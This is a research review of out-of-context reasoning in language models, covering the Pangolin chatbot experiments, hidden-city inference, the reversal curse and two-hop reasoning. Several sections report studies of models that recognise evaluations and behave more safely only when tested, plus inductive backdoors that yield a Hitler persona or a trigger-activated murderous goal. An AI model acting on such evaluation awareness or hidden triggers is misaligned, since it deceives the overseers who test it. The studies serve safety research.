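# Out-of-context reasoning: how language models act on facts they have only read about in training

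## From description to behaviour: the idea and the first experiments

Out-of-context reasoning is a language model's ability to reach a conclusion from facts it learned in training, when neither the facts nor the reasoning steps appear in the prompt or the output. In its best-known form, the model acts on a description it read in training. For example, researchers train a model on text about a chatbot that answers in German, then prompt the model as that chatbot with a question in English. The model replies in German, although the training text contained no examples of the chatbot's replies.

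A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Developers train it in two phases. Pretraining on a vast body of text produces a "base model", which continues whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set. Both phases adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that hold everything it has learned. When a user later supplies a prompt, the context consists of that prompt and the model's output so far. Models do much of their visible work in the context, where they learn a task from instructions or examples in the prompt (in-context learning) or write out intermediate steps before answering (chain of thought). A human overseer can read all of this, but can't read out-of-context reasoning because it happens in the parameters.

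Training text can describe a behaviour, as in "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", or demonstrate it, as in an English question followed by a German reply. It is unsurprising that demonstrations work, because predicting the next word of a demonstration amounts to imitating it. But a model could learn to reproduce the sentence about Pangolin perfectly and still answer in English when addressed as Pangolin.

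### What counts as out-of-context

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) uses an invented AI, Pangolin, to make the idea concrete. The model is fine-tuned on two facts in separate documents: a fictitious company, Latent AI, makes Pangolin, and Pangolin answers in German. The model is then asked how Latent's AI would reply to "What's the weather like today?" The prompt contains neither "Pangolin" nor "German", so to reply in German the model must combine the two facts and act on the result. This is a two-hop problem. If the prompt names Pangolin, the model needs only one of the facts, and the problem is one-hop.

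The experiment rules out two simpler explanations for the German reply. The prompt does not include the instruction to answer in German, so the model is not simply following it. Nor can the model be repeating a memorised answer, because the fine-tuning set does not contain this question with a German reply.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "out-of-context learning" in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, to distinguish it from in-context learning. They gave famous people random strings as aliases and fine-tuned a model on definitions of the aliases ("this alias means Cleopatra") and questions about them, each in a separate document. Consistent definitions improved the model's answers to new questions, even though it could learn what an alias meant only from text outside the prompt.

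Berglund and colleagues defined out-of-context reasoning in terms of a prompt *x* and a training document *d* whose connection is not obvious and takes a sophisticated understanding of both to see. A model reasons out of context if *d* influences its output on *x*. They admit that "sophisticated" has no rigorous meaning here, but the intuition is that a human expert would see the connection and a crude measure of word similarity would miss it. They also grant that nearly everything a language model does fits the definition to some degree, so much depends on the experimental design, and in particular on whether the model would have given the same output without training on *d*.

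*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a primer by the researcher who managed the 2023 project, defines the term more broadly. It covers any conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning is absent from the context. In one example, a model is asked who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and it immediately answers "Camilo José Cela". Another example is arithmetic done without writing out the steps. This doesn't fit the narrower definition, which requires the facts to come from training, because every number is in the prompt and no particular training document matters.

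### Seven chatbots

For their first experiment, Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with one task, and fine-tuned base models on descriptions of them. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3 in four sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA-1 in two sizes, with 7 and 13 billion. All are very weak by the standards of 2026, and none had been trained to follow instructions. In each test, the model answered 100 questions as each chatbot, and its score was the share of answers that correctly performed that chatbot's task, averaged over the seven. GPT-3-175B scored 2% before any fine-tuning.

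The simplest version of the experiment failed. The fine-tuning set described each chatbot in a single sentence, repeated 300 times. GPT-3-175B scored at most 6%, and did better after one pass through the data than after five. Berglund and colleagues attributed the excess over 2% to noise in the automatic grading of one task.

They then had ChatGPT rephrase five handwritten versions of each description until they had 300 rephrasings per chatbot, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". They checked by hand that no rephrasing contained an example of the task. With these rephrasings and without any demonstrations, GPT-3-175B scored 17%.

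They also tried adding demonstrations from three further chatbots that never appeared in the test, such as one that answers in French. They hoped a model would learn from these that descriptions predict behaviour, and apply this to the other seven chatbots. Without paraphrases, accuracy stayed near zero despite the demonstrations. With paraphrases and 50 demonstrations per extra chatbot, GPT-3-175B reached 37% accuracy with the standard test prompt. Paraphrases were therefore both necessary and sufficient in this set-up. Accuracy beat the baseline once a tenth of the descriptions were paraphrases and the rest were copies.

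Berglund and colleagues left open why wording matters so much. A natural guess is that training on 300 copies of one sentence rewards memorising a string of words, whereas 300 different sentences have little in common except the fact. They tried paraphrases because ordinary web text also states any well-known fact in many phrasings.

Models did much worse on the two-hop version. The prompt referred to a chatbot only by an alias, such as its maker or its "64k context window", and separate documents, also paraphrased, linked the alias to the chatbot's name. The best score was 9%, from LLaMA-13B. With one form of prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German on most of the test questions, which is hard to explain unless they had combined the two facts. Accuracy on the other tasks was close to zero.

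Berglund and colleagues found no recited descriptions in ten sampled outputs per task, which suggests that the models were not using ordinary chain of thought, in which they would write out the rule before applying it. The demonstrations did contain such a step ("I am Oryx, so I must respond in French"), but the standard test prompt had a different format. Prompts meant to encourage such recitation gave no significant advantage. The check was small, though, and the grading was lenient. A reply to the calling-code task counted as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it.

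### Model size, and what the averages hide

Accuracy rose with model size. On the standard one-hop prompt, the four GPT-3 models scored 10%, 14%, 29% and 37%, from smallest to largest, and the order was broadly similar under other prompts. The trend was less consistent in the scores for single tasks, which were averaged over three fine-tuning runs with paraphrases and demonstrations.

| Chatbot and task | Ada (smallest) | Babbage | Curie | Davinci (175B) |
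|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka: always give one fixed phrase | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Raccoon: give the antonym | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Aardvark: give a country's calling code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Narwhal: name the sentiment | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Kakapo: extract a name | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Pangolin: answer in German | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Albatross: answer incorrectly | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

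Nearly all of the smallest model's score comes from Quokka, whose task is to say "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" whatever the question. That phrase occurs in the descriptions themselves, so the model might produce it simply by associating the name with those words. Without Quokka, the two smallest models average about 2% and the largest about 25%. Pangolin, the best-known example, scored zero at every size of GPT-3 on this prompt. The evidence for a size effect is thin in the LLaMA-1 family, where the single-task scores average roughly 22% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 23% for the 13-billion one. The GPT-3 trend has better support, because Berglund and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment on a separate set of automatically chosen tasks.

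Scores may rise with model size because larger models are better at finding and applying a learned description, or just because they are better at the tasks. A model that never learned the calling code for Zimbabwe, for example, will fail as Aardvark however well it has absorbed the description. To separate the two explanations, Berglund and colleagues also measured accuracy with each description placed directly in the prompt. These in-context scores were consistently higher than the out-of-context ones, and the gap widened between the 6.7-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models. Part of the improvement with size therefore reflects greater competence at the tasks, but the ratio between the two scores followed no steady pattern, and the data were too noisy to estimate how large that part is.

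Given enough data, even the smallest models learned to answer reworded questions about what a chatbot does almost perfectly. But they could say that Pangolin speaks German and still not reply in German when acting as Pangolin. Larger models were better mostly at acting on such descriptions.

*Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023), a second study from the same year, set descriptions against demonstrations and found a much weaker effect of model size. Meinke and Evans fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on dialogues in which an assistant refuses every medical question, and added statements, in 200 phrasings each, that it should give advice about certain body parts missing from the dialogues. The statements raised the log-odds of giving advice by only 0.58, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a 1% chance becomes roughly 2%. In a companion task on GPT-3-style models, from 330 million to 175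 billion parameters, the influence of descriptions grew surprisingly little with size. The two studies' results are compatible because Berglund and colleagues counted how often models fully performed the described behaviour, with no demonstrations to the contrary, while Meinke and Evans measured small shifts in probability when demonstrations contradicted the descriptions. Descriptions seem to have some influence even on small models, and size matters more for turning that influence into competent performance.

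Two years later, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested the reverse inference, from behaviour to name, on a stronger model, GPT-4o. They trained it on descriptions of Pangolin, Albatross and a new chatbot, Axolotl, which favours words that begin with vowels. Then they showed it sample replies in the prompt and asked for its name. After one or more German replies, it called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, but it already did so 49% of the time with no replies. It failed to identify Albatross or Axolotl, and the smaller GPT-4o mini failed on all three. Training on the descriptions first did make GPT-4o quicker to learn Axolotl's habit from demonstrations. After four rounds of fine-tuning, it reached the level that a copy without that training reached after seven. Results still varied across tasks, even with GPT-4o.

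The same ability can also produce errors. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue from experiments on five models that fine-tuning on new facts leads a model to associate concepts whether or not they are causally linked. The model generalises correctly if the link is real and hallucinates otherwise.

### Passing a test by having read about it

Berglund and colleagues used German-speaking chatbots to study situational awareness, which they define as a model's knowledge of how models like it are built and tested, its ability to recognise which stage of that process it is in, and its understanding that these facts apply to itself. They illustrate the last condition with an example from philosophy, in which Brad Pitt, who has total amnesia, reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication, but does nothing about it until it occurs to him that he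 might be Brad Pitt.

Their worry runs as follows. Pretraining text includes papers and code that explain how safety tests work. A model that could connect an unlabelled test question with a paper about that test could pass on first sight, and then behave differently once in use. If it needed chain of thought to make the connection, overseers could catch it by reading the reasoning, which is why the experiments concern reasoning without written steps. The Pangolin set-up is a miniature of this: the description stands in for the paper, and the chatbot's task for the test. (The same study also asked whether models learn to favour the more reliable of two sources, and whether a description can lead a model to a loophole in its reward.)

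The experiments leave out a good deal, as Berglund and colleagues acknowledge. The tasks are toys, and even a perfect score would not show a dangerous degree of situational awareness. GPT-3 could already produce German from pretraining, so the description only had to trigger an existing skill. The fine-tuning sets were small and uniform, with about 3,000 documents in the one-hop case. Mixing in ordinary web text until it made up 80% of the data lowered accuracy only modestly, but that is still far from pretraining. The experiments also do not test the Brad Pitt condition, because a model can imitate Pangolin without any notion that it is Pangolin.

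Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) tested this worry in *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*. They fine-tuned three families of models on about 106 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic documents describing seven typical traits of evaluations. The models then scored safer on safety benchmarks. This result is close to the worry raised in the 2023 paper, but the documents described tests in general, and the models did not need to recognise a particular one.

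Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, came closer to the Pangolin design. They invented a company whose models add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested, and had GPT-4.1 turn eleven facts about it into 164,470 varied documents. This is the paraphrase technique at a much larger scale, now known as synthetic document fine-tuning. After training on the documents, Qwen3.5-27B did add the sign when it took a prompt for a test. But it also reasoned about this at length in its chain of thought, so this first result is not out-of-context reasoning in the strict sense. Donnelly and colleagues had to train that reasoning away with edited examples. When told that it belonged to the fictitious company's family of models, the finished model marked 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge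 test, 14.8% in a collection of real user conversations, and only 5% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. These rates don't reflect the effect of the descriptions alone, because the later training included demonstrations of the sign.

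## Inferring a fact that no training document states

In the chatbot experiments, some training document always stated the fact the model needed. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could infer an unstated fact from many training documents that each give only partial evidence for it. They named this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning.

Each task has a hidden value *z* and two procedures that depend on it, one for generating the training documents *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ and one for generating the test questions. Researchers fine-tune a model on the documents, then ask it the questions with none of the documents in the prompt. The questions differ in form from the documents, so to do well on them a model must learn *z*, not just how to continue the documents.

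### Five unnamed cities

In the best-known task, the unstated fact is the location of a city identified only by a code such as "City 50337". One training document gives its distance from Santiago as 11,800 km, and another states that it lies north of Kinshasa. The distance from Santiago places the city on a circle, and distances from other known cities narrow the location to Paris. No document states that the city is Paris.

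Treutlein and colleagues hid five cities in this way (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 documents, 5,045 per city. They compared each hidden city with 500 known ones, all at least 2,000 km away, so that a short distance to a nearby town couldn't reveal the answer. They also added random errors of up to 200 km so that the model couldn't match the distances to figures memorised in pretraining.

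Ten models fine-tuned on such data named the right city 56% of the time on average. The researchers also asked which of five dishes people commonly eat in the hidden city, with the four wrong dishes drawn from neighbouring countries. The models put 57% probability on the right one, compared with 20% for random guessing. This two-hop question requires the model to get from the code to a country and then from the country to its food.

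The set-up favoured the models in some ways. The models were told in every prompt that the codes stood for real cities. The 56% figure excludes refusals. All five cities are famous, because the method worked badly on less famous ones. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models answered Istanbul, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities in the training data. Expectations from pretraining could evidently outweigh the distances in the documents.

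### Functions, coins and parities

In the second task, 19 simple arithmetic functions are given random six-letter names. Each training document is a few lines of Python code that apply a function to a number and print the result. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 could write a correct definition of most of the simple functions. It could also invert them, giving the input for a stated output, although it had only seen inputs followed by outputs. It thus seems to avoid the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to produce A when prompted with B. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model drew on what it already knew about inverting functions.

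The models defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but almost never defined *x* + 5 correctly, often answering *x* + 2 or *x* + 3 instead. They could define functions as unusual as *x* + 883, so they weren't just recognising familiar textbook examples. Combining two functions was much harder, even after training on combinations of eight of the other functions. Scores beat the baseline by 6 percentage points for applying one function to the output of another, and by 20 points for adding or subtracting functions.

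In the coins task, each document reports the result of one flip, and *z* is the coin's bias. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have a 70% or an 80% chance of landing heads. An ideal observer needs 122 flips to identify which with an error rate below 10%. The models therefore had to combine evidence from more than a hundred documents.

When asked directly for the coin's bias, every model preferred the answer 0.8, including those trained on a 0.7 coin. But the models trained on the 0.8 coin preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could use the strength of that preference to correctly sort 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models by the coin they were trained on. This shows that the models' parameters contained information about the bias, which is a weaker result than showing that the models could report it correctly. GPT-3.5 could also say which way a coin was biased, but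 it couldn't tell a biased coin from a fair one.

In all these tasks, the model might store what it learns under a name, such as "City 50337". The mixture task removes the name by leaving the functions unlabeled. Each fine-tuning run uses two functions from a set of five, and each document shows three input-output pairs from one of the two. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but it scored poorly, though above the baseline, when asked to pick the two functions from a list.

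In the last task, parity, the hidden values are variables that are each 0 or 1. Each document gives only whether the sum of several variables is odd or even, so a single document reveals nothing about any one variable. GPT-3.5 still assigned the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing, and Meta's Llama 3 gave similar results.

### Ruling out guesses and recall

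A model asked to define an unknown function might say *x* + 14 because of a general bias toward that answer. Treutlein and colleagues therefore used a shuffled-name baseline for questions with free-form answers. They took the correct answer for one name and measured how often the same model gave it when asked about the other names. A model that always answers with one of the 19 functions but hasn't learned which name goes with which scores 1 in 19, or about 5%. For most multiple-choice questions, the baseline was the untrained model's score, which captures any existing bias toward the correct option.

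The model probably infers *z* during training, as thousands of small updates to its parameters add up, rather than by recalling several memorised documents when it reads the question and working out *z* then. To test the second explanation, the researchers put up to 200 of the documents in GPT-3.5's prompt and had it answer without chain of thought. It did no better than the baseline on cities, coins and parity. On functions and mixtures it beat the baseline but still did worse than the fine-tuned models. If a model can't infer *z* from documents in its prompt, it is unlikely to infer it from documents it has to recall first.

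This argument has a gap, because the fine-tuned models saw thousands of relevant documents rather than 200. But increasing the number of in-context documents from 10 to 200 made little difference, which suggests that quantity was not the main obstacle. Stronger models did score higher in context, but on the cities task even GPT-4o did worse in context than the fine-tuned models.

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. On the coins, mixtures and parity tasks, GPT-4 predicted the training documents no better than GPT-3.5 did, so its lead there must come from inferring more from what it learned. This doesn't show that size is the cause, because OpenAI had not disclosed how the models' architectures or fine-tuning methods differed, and the researchers could only access the models through its fine-tuning service.

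### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied what fine-tuning changes inside a model. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which successive layers update. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B by training a small add-on to a single layer, leaving the original parameters unchanged. They then recorded what the add-on contributed to the activations at 40 positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the contributions lay along a single line, so the add-on did little more than add one fixed vector, which researchers call a steering vector.

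They then dropped the add-on and trained a single vector from scratch, adding it to the activations only where the code name appeared. This worked at least as well as fine-tuning on the cities and functions tasks. It also worked on a third task, in which a model is trained to always take the riskier option, or always the safer one, and then has to describe its own attitude to risk.

Their explanation is that the model already has a representation of Tokyo from pretraining, which it uses to answer questions about the city. Training on distances finds a vector that activates this representation whenever the code name appears. The model can then answer questions about food or language without further training, because everything it knows about Tokyo is already linked to the representation.

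This explains the jump from distances to food well, but it covers only part of the evidence. Wang and colleagues tested one model, and did not test coins, parity or mixtures, where there is no name to attach a vector to. When they fine-tuned every layer instead of one, the model almost completely failed the city and function questions, probably because it overfitted the training data. The vectors are also puzzling because they bore little resemblance to the obvious candidate, the difference between the activations for the real name and for the code, and they differed considerably between training runs.

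*Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a similar experiment on relations such as "a is less than b" and "b is less than c". The experiment trains only the vectors that represent the new names, then tests whether the model can infer facts that no training text states, such as "a is less than c". The models mostly beat chance but were not consistent. Training a name's vector is evidently enough to support some of these inferences, though not reliably.

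If fine-tuning works by connecting to representations that already exist, its success should depend on how good those representations are. Yang and Park (2026) tested this in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small models from scratch on geometric statements about 5,175 cities, varying only the random starting point and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, with each group of cities drawn from only one of two parts of the world. All 278 had done about equally well in pretraining, but their accuracy on groups that mixed the two parts ranged from 7% to 50%. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying each city's true coordinates as part of its internal representation raised this accuracy from 17% to 90%, while supplying shuffled coordinates left it at 17%.

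Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, found a related instability in a full-sized language model. They repeated the city and function tasks on copies of OLMo 3 saved at different points in its pretraining. The ability to name the hidden city or function appeared and disappeared from one copy to the next, while performance on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. A single failed test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the underlying representations break and recover during pretraining.

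### Whether "reasoning" is the right word

One critic of the 2024 results anticipated much of this explanation. The critic argued that the model already has the concept of subtracting 176, and can talk about it, before fine-tuning. Each training example then slightly strengthens the link between the unknown name and that concept, until the name reliably triggers it. On this view, the process shouldn't be called reasoning unless a model reasons every time it produces a word.

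One of the paper's authors agreed that such an account could explain the results, but pointed out that the models predicted the training data much more reliably than they stated *z* or answered questions about it. If fine-tuning only activated a concept the model already had, one might expect these abilities to be correlated. In an informal check on the functions task, the correlation between a model's accuracy on inputs outside the training range and its accuracy in defining the function was only about 0.16.

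The reply shows that the link is often partial, but it doesn't really answer the objection to the word "reasoning". Evans, a co-author of the 2024 study, later took the broader view that inductive inference is a kind of reasoning, and that some of it may happen during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data. That seems to describe the coin and parity tasks better, since training combines the evidence from many documents and the finished model may only be looking up the result.

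Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the vowel-heavy replies of the chatbot Axolotl and asked it for its name after each of seven rounds. Through the first five rounds, it was more likely than before to answer "Axolotl", although none of the replies contained that name. By the sixth, it was less likely to, perhaps because it was forgetting the descriptions of the chatbots.

Imran and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may take two hidden steps, inferring a rule from the replies and then a name from the rule, or training may only have associated the name with the behaviour, so that the model recalls one when it encounters the other. They suggest that a question such as "Are you named after an amphibian?" could help to show which explanation is right, because association alone would not support the extra step.

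### Deleting a fact and leaving the evidence

A practical problem motivated Treutlein and colleagues. A developer who doesn't want a model to know something dangerous, such as how to synthesise a pathogen, might delete every statement of it from the training data. But evidence for the fact may remain elsewhere, for instance in descriptions of standard laboratory procedures. The cities task illustrates the problem on a small scale. A filter that searched for "City 50337 is Paris" would find nothing to delete, and the model would still learn the fact. Deleting whole subject areas would remove more of the evidence, but also much legitimate knowledge.

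It is uncertain how far these results carry over to real training data. The fine-tuning sets contained thousands of documents about one narrow question, whereas the clues to a dangerous fact would be scattered among vast amounts of irrelevant text. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to infer a fact from such scattered clues, though they noted that the greater variety of pretraining data might help. Another difference is that models already know cities and simple functions well, but might have no existing representation of a censored fact.

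This kind of inference can also change a model's character. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model on 90 biographical attributes that match Adolf Hitler. No attribute was harmful or identified him by itself. The model took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned, meaning that it behaved badly well beyond the subjects of the training data. A filter that checks for poisoned documents one at a time would have missed these.

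A model can also infer a whole historical period from a narrow habit. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to use outdated names for birds, it behaved as though it were living in the 19th century and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. They also trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second Terminator film. When they told it that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. This training data had shown only the good goals, so the model must have inferred both the trigger and the bad behaviour from what it knew about the films.

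Wen and colleagues ran a similar experiment but put the biographical facts in the prompt, so it tested in-context learning. The largest OLMo 3 model named Hitler around 90% of the time from about two trillion tokens of pretraining onwards. Further questions about his life required the model to use that identity to answer with facts not in the prompt, and its accuracy on them swung between 20% and 95% from one saved copy of the model to the next.

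The extent of such generalisation may be easier to predict than its direction, although Betley and colleagues describe it as unpredictable. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on openly unsafe or flattering answers in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others. The rate in the training field predicted the rate in other fields fairly well, even for a model left out of the original calculation. But a developer can use this method only if they already know which behaviour to measure, and that is hard to tell from 90 harmless answers.

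## Reversed facts, chained facts and the effect of model size

A model that can identify an unnamed city as Paris from distances may still fail at much simpler inferences. After learning from training text that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film, it may be unable to name the film's director. It may learn that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, yet fail to answer where Russ's spouse was born. Newer models are much better at combining facts learned in pretraining, but there is little sign of similar progress in combining facts from fine-tuning or in reversing facts.

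### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, defined the first of these failures precisely. Suppose the training text says "*n* is *d*", where *n* is a name and *d* a description, and always puts the name first. The model suffers from the reversal curse if, when prompted with *d*, it gives *n* no higher probability than a random name *n*ᵣ, so that P(*n* | *d*) ≤ P(*n*ᵣ | *d*). This condition is stricter than a wrong answer, because it means that training had no detectable effect in the reverse direction.

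To test for it, they invented celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 rewordings of each fact. Some facts always had the name first and others the description first. A third group appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed. On the description-first facts, GPT-3-175B scored 96.7% when the question followed the trained order and 0.1% when it reversed it. On the name-first facts, it scored 50% in the trained order and 0% in reverse, where it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

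None of the changes the researchers tried helped. Rewording the facts had made the difference between failure and success in the chatbot experiments, but here it had no effect as long as the rewordings kept the original order. The result was the same for GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, for a LLaMA-1 model, and for a dataset of 40,000 documents instead of 3,000.

GPT-4 easily infers "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, so the models don't lack the logic. A model might also make this deduction in training without showing it, since it predicts what people write, and Berglund and colleagues concede that they can't test this directly. But people who write "A is B" in one place often write "B is A" in another, so a good predictor of human text should raise the probability of the reversed sentence whether or not it has deduced anything.

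They also tested for the effect with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name the parent in 79% of questions about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. Given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him as her son. This evidence is weaker, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid questions about private individuals. LLaMA-1 base models, which had no such training, showed the same gap.

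In a third experiment, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-1 models of up to 30 billion parameters on 1,100 rules that pair a question with an answer. One version put the question first ("Answer this question with that answer") and the other put the answer first ("Answer with this when you see that question"). The training data also included examples of 1,000 of the rules being followed, and the models were tested on the other 100. Every model scored above 80% with question-first rules and below 7% with answer-first rules, which is probably no better than chance. The two versions mean the same thing, so a description's effect on behaviour can depend on whether it mentions the situation before the response.

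### Why next-word training works in one direction

Training a model on "A is B" adjusts its parameters to make B more probable after A. Answering the reverse question requires producing A after B, which this training does not reward. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier proof that, in a simplified one-layer model, training drives the forward probability towards one while the reverse probability never exceeds that of a random guess.

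Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, found a way to teach a model the reverse direction without reversed text. Their "identity bridge" consists of sentences that map a name to itself, such as "The name of Bob is Bob", and so add no information.

A single couple is enough to show the idea behind their proof. Alice's husband is Bob, and a table holds the model's scores for each pairing of a name in the question with a name in the answer:

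| | Question mentions Alice | Question mentions Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is Alice | 0 | *t* |
| Answer is Bob | 1 | 0 |

The forward fact sets the 1, and *t* stands for the reverse fact. In a model this simple, training favours the table with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values, a measure of complexity). Without the identity sentences, the norm is 1 + *t*, so training leaves *t* at zero. The identity sentences turn the table's two fixed zeros into ones. The norm then becomes √(5 − 2*t* + *t*²) for *t* between 0 and 1, which is smallest at *t* = 1, so the model learns the reverse fact.

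The recipe worked in a real model only in a particular form. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 invented couples. With plain identity sentences for both partners, the model never learned the reverse facts. When they replaced "The name of Alice is Alice" with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated the forward fact six times, the model could name Bob's wife about half the time, compared with almost never when trained on the forward facts alone.

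They show that this form makes reversal an ordinary case of out-of-context reasoning. The model learns that "Alice's husband" has the name Bob and the wife Alice. It also learns that "Bob" has the name Bob, and generalises that "Bob" has the wife Alice too.

Reversal is therefore possible under next-word training, but the recipe is fragile. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers to 10% when they were three tokens long. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on the strength of weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small. Someone also has to write a tailored sentence for every fact, which is almost as much work as writing the fact in reverse.

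### Remedies that store the fact twice

Another approach changes what the model predicts. In masked training, the model sees a sentence with some words hidden and predicts those words from the text on both sides. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two versions of this method on the invented celebrities. BERT-Large, an older model that reads in both directions, scored 86% on reversed questions. Gemma 3 4B, which reads from left to right, scored 45% when trained on a copy of each sentence with words hidden, followed by the full sentence.

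They then repeated the training without ever hiding A, the item that the reversed question asks for. Accuracy fell to 0%. The method had worked because hiding A gave the model practice at predicting A from B.

Inside the successful models, the activations for a fact and for its reverse were far apart. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognize whether a step between activations led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. In Gemma, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from steps to unrelated facts, and in BERT, it mostly confused them with steps to other facts about the same subject. The models seem to have stored each fact and its reverse separately, though a simple classifier would miss a more complicated link between them.

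Masked diffusion models, which write by filling in blanks in any order, suffer less from the reversal curse for a related reason. According to Jeon and colleagues, learning to fill in A in "[blank] is B" strengthens an association from B to A. The model can reuse that association for "B is [blank]" because a word's position affects how much attention it receives but not what it contributes. The model must still be trained to predict A from B. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites recent analyses in which reversal failures persist even though these models attend to words on both sides of a blank.

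Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much more capable model than GPT-3, also fails the reversed questions after ordinary fine-tuning. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned it on the invented celebrities, and allowing it 16 tries per question made no difference.

They next used reinforcement learning to teach the model to write out its reasoning before answering, which improved its accuracy. Asked who swam with the mythical Kraken, the model listed people it could recall, recalled each one's description and checked it against the question. Each recall goes from name to description, as in training, so the model never has to reverse a fact. The search fails if the right name never comes up or the model recalls a description incorrectly, and accuracy stayed well below what the model achieved with the facts in its prompt. This method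 is chain of thought rather than out-of-context reasoning.

### Joining two facts

Written reasoning helps far more with chained facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught four models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o, facts about invented couples and the cities where they were born, with the two facts of each chain in separate documents. For 450 of the 693 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer as an example. On the other 243, the models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and answered the two-hop questions well when they could reason step by step, but did no better than chance when they had to answer at once. In the two models where the researchers could measure the probabilities of these immediate answers, the correct city was about as likely as a random one.

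This fits the chatbot experiments, where the best two-hop score was 9%. Model size made no visible difference, since GPT-4o failed as completely as the 8-billion-parameter model. Balesni and colleagues also found that forcing Llama 3 to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second didn't help, and neither did rewarding it for representing the spouse internally.

Llama 3 8B could, however, join the facts when both appeared in the same training document. It could also join a new fact to one it had known since pretraining. For example, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. Its accuracy on such questions averaged about 20%, and no document linked the person to the answer, so recall can't explain the correct answers. The question about food in the hidden-cities experiment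 also required the model to join a new fact to an old one.

Results differ again when both facts come from pretraining, but some document may already state the combined answer. A later test made this less likely by using odd combinations, such as asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year you get by adding the atomic number of lanthanum to 1900. Each type of question had so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop ones, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

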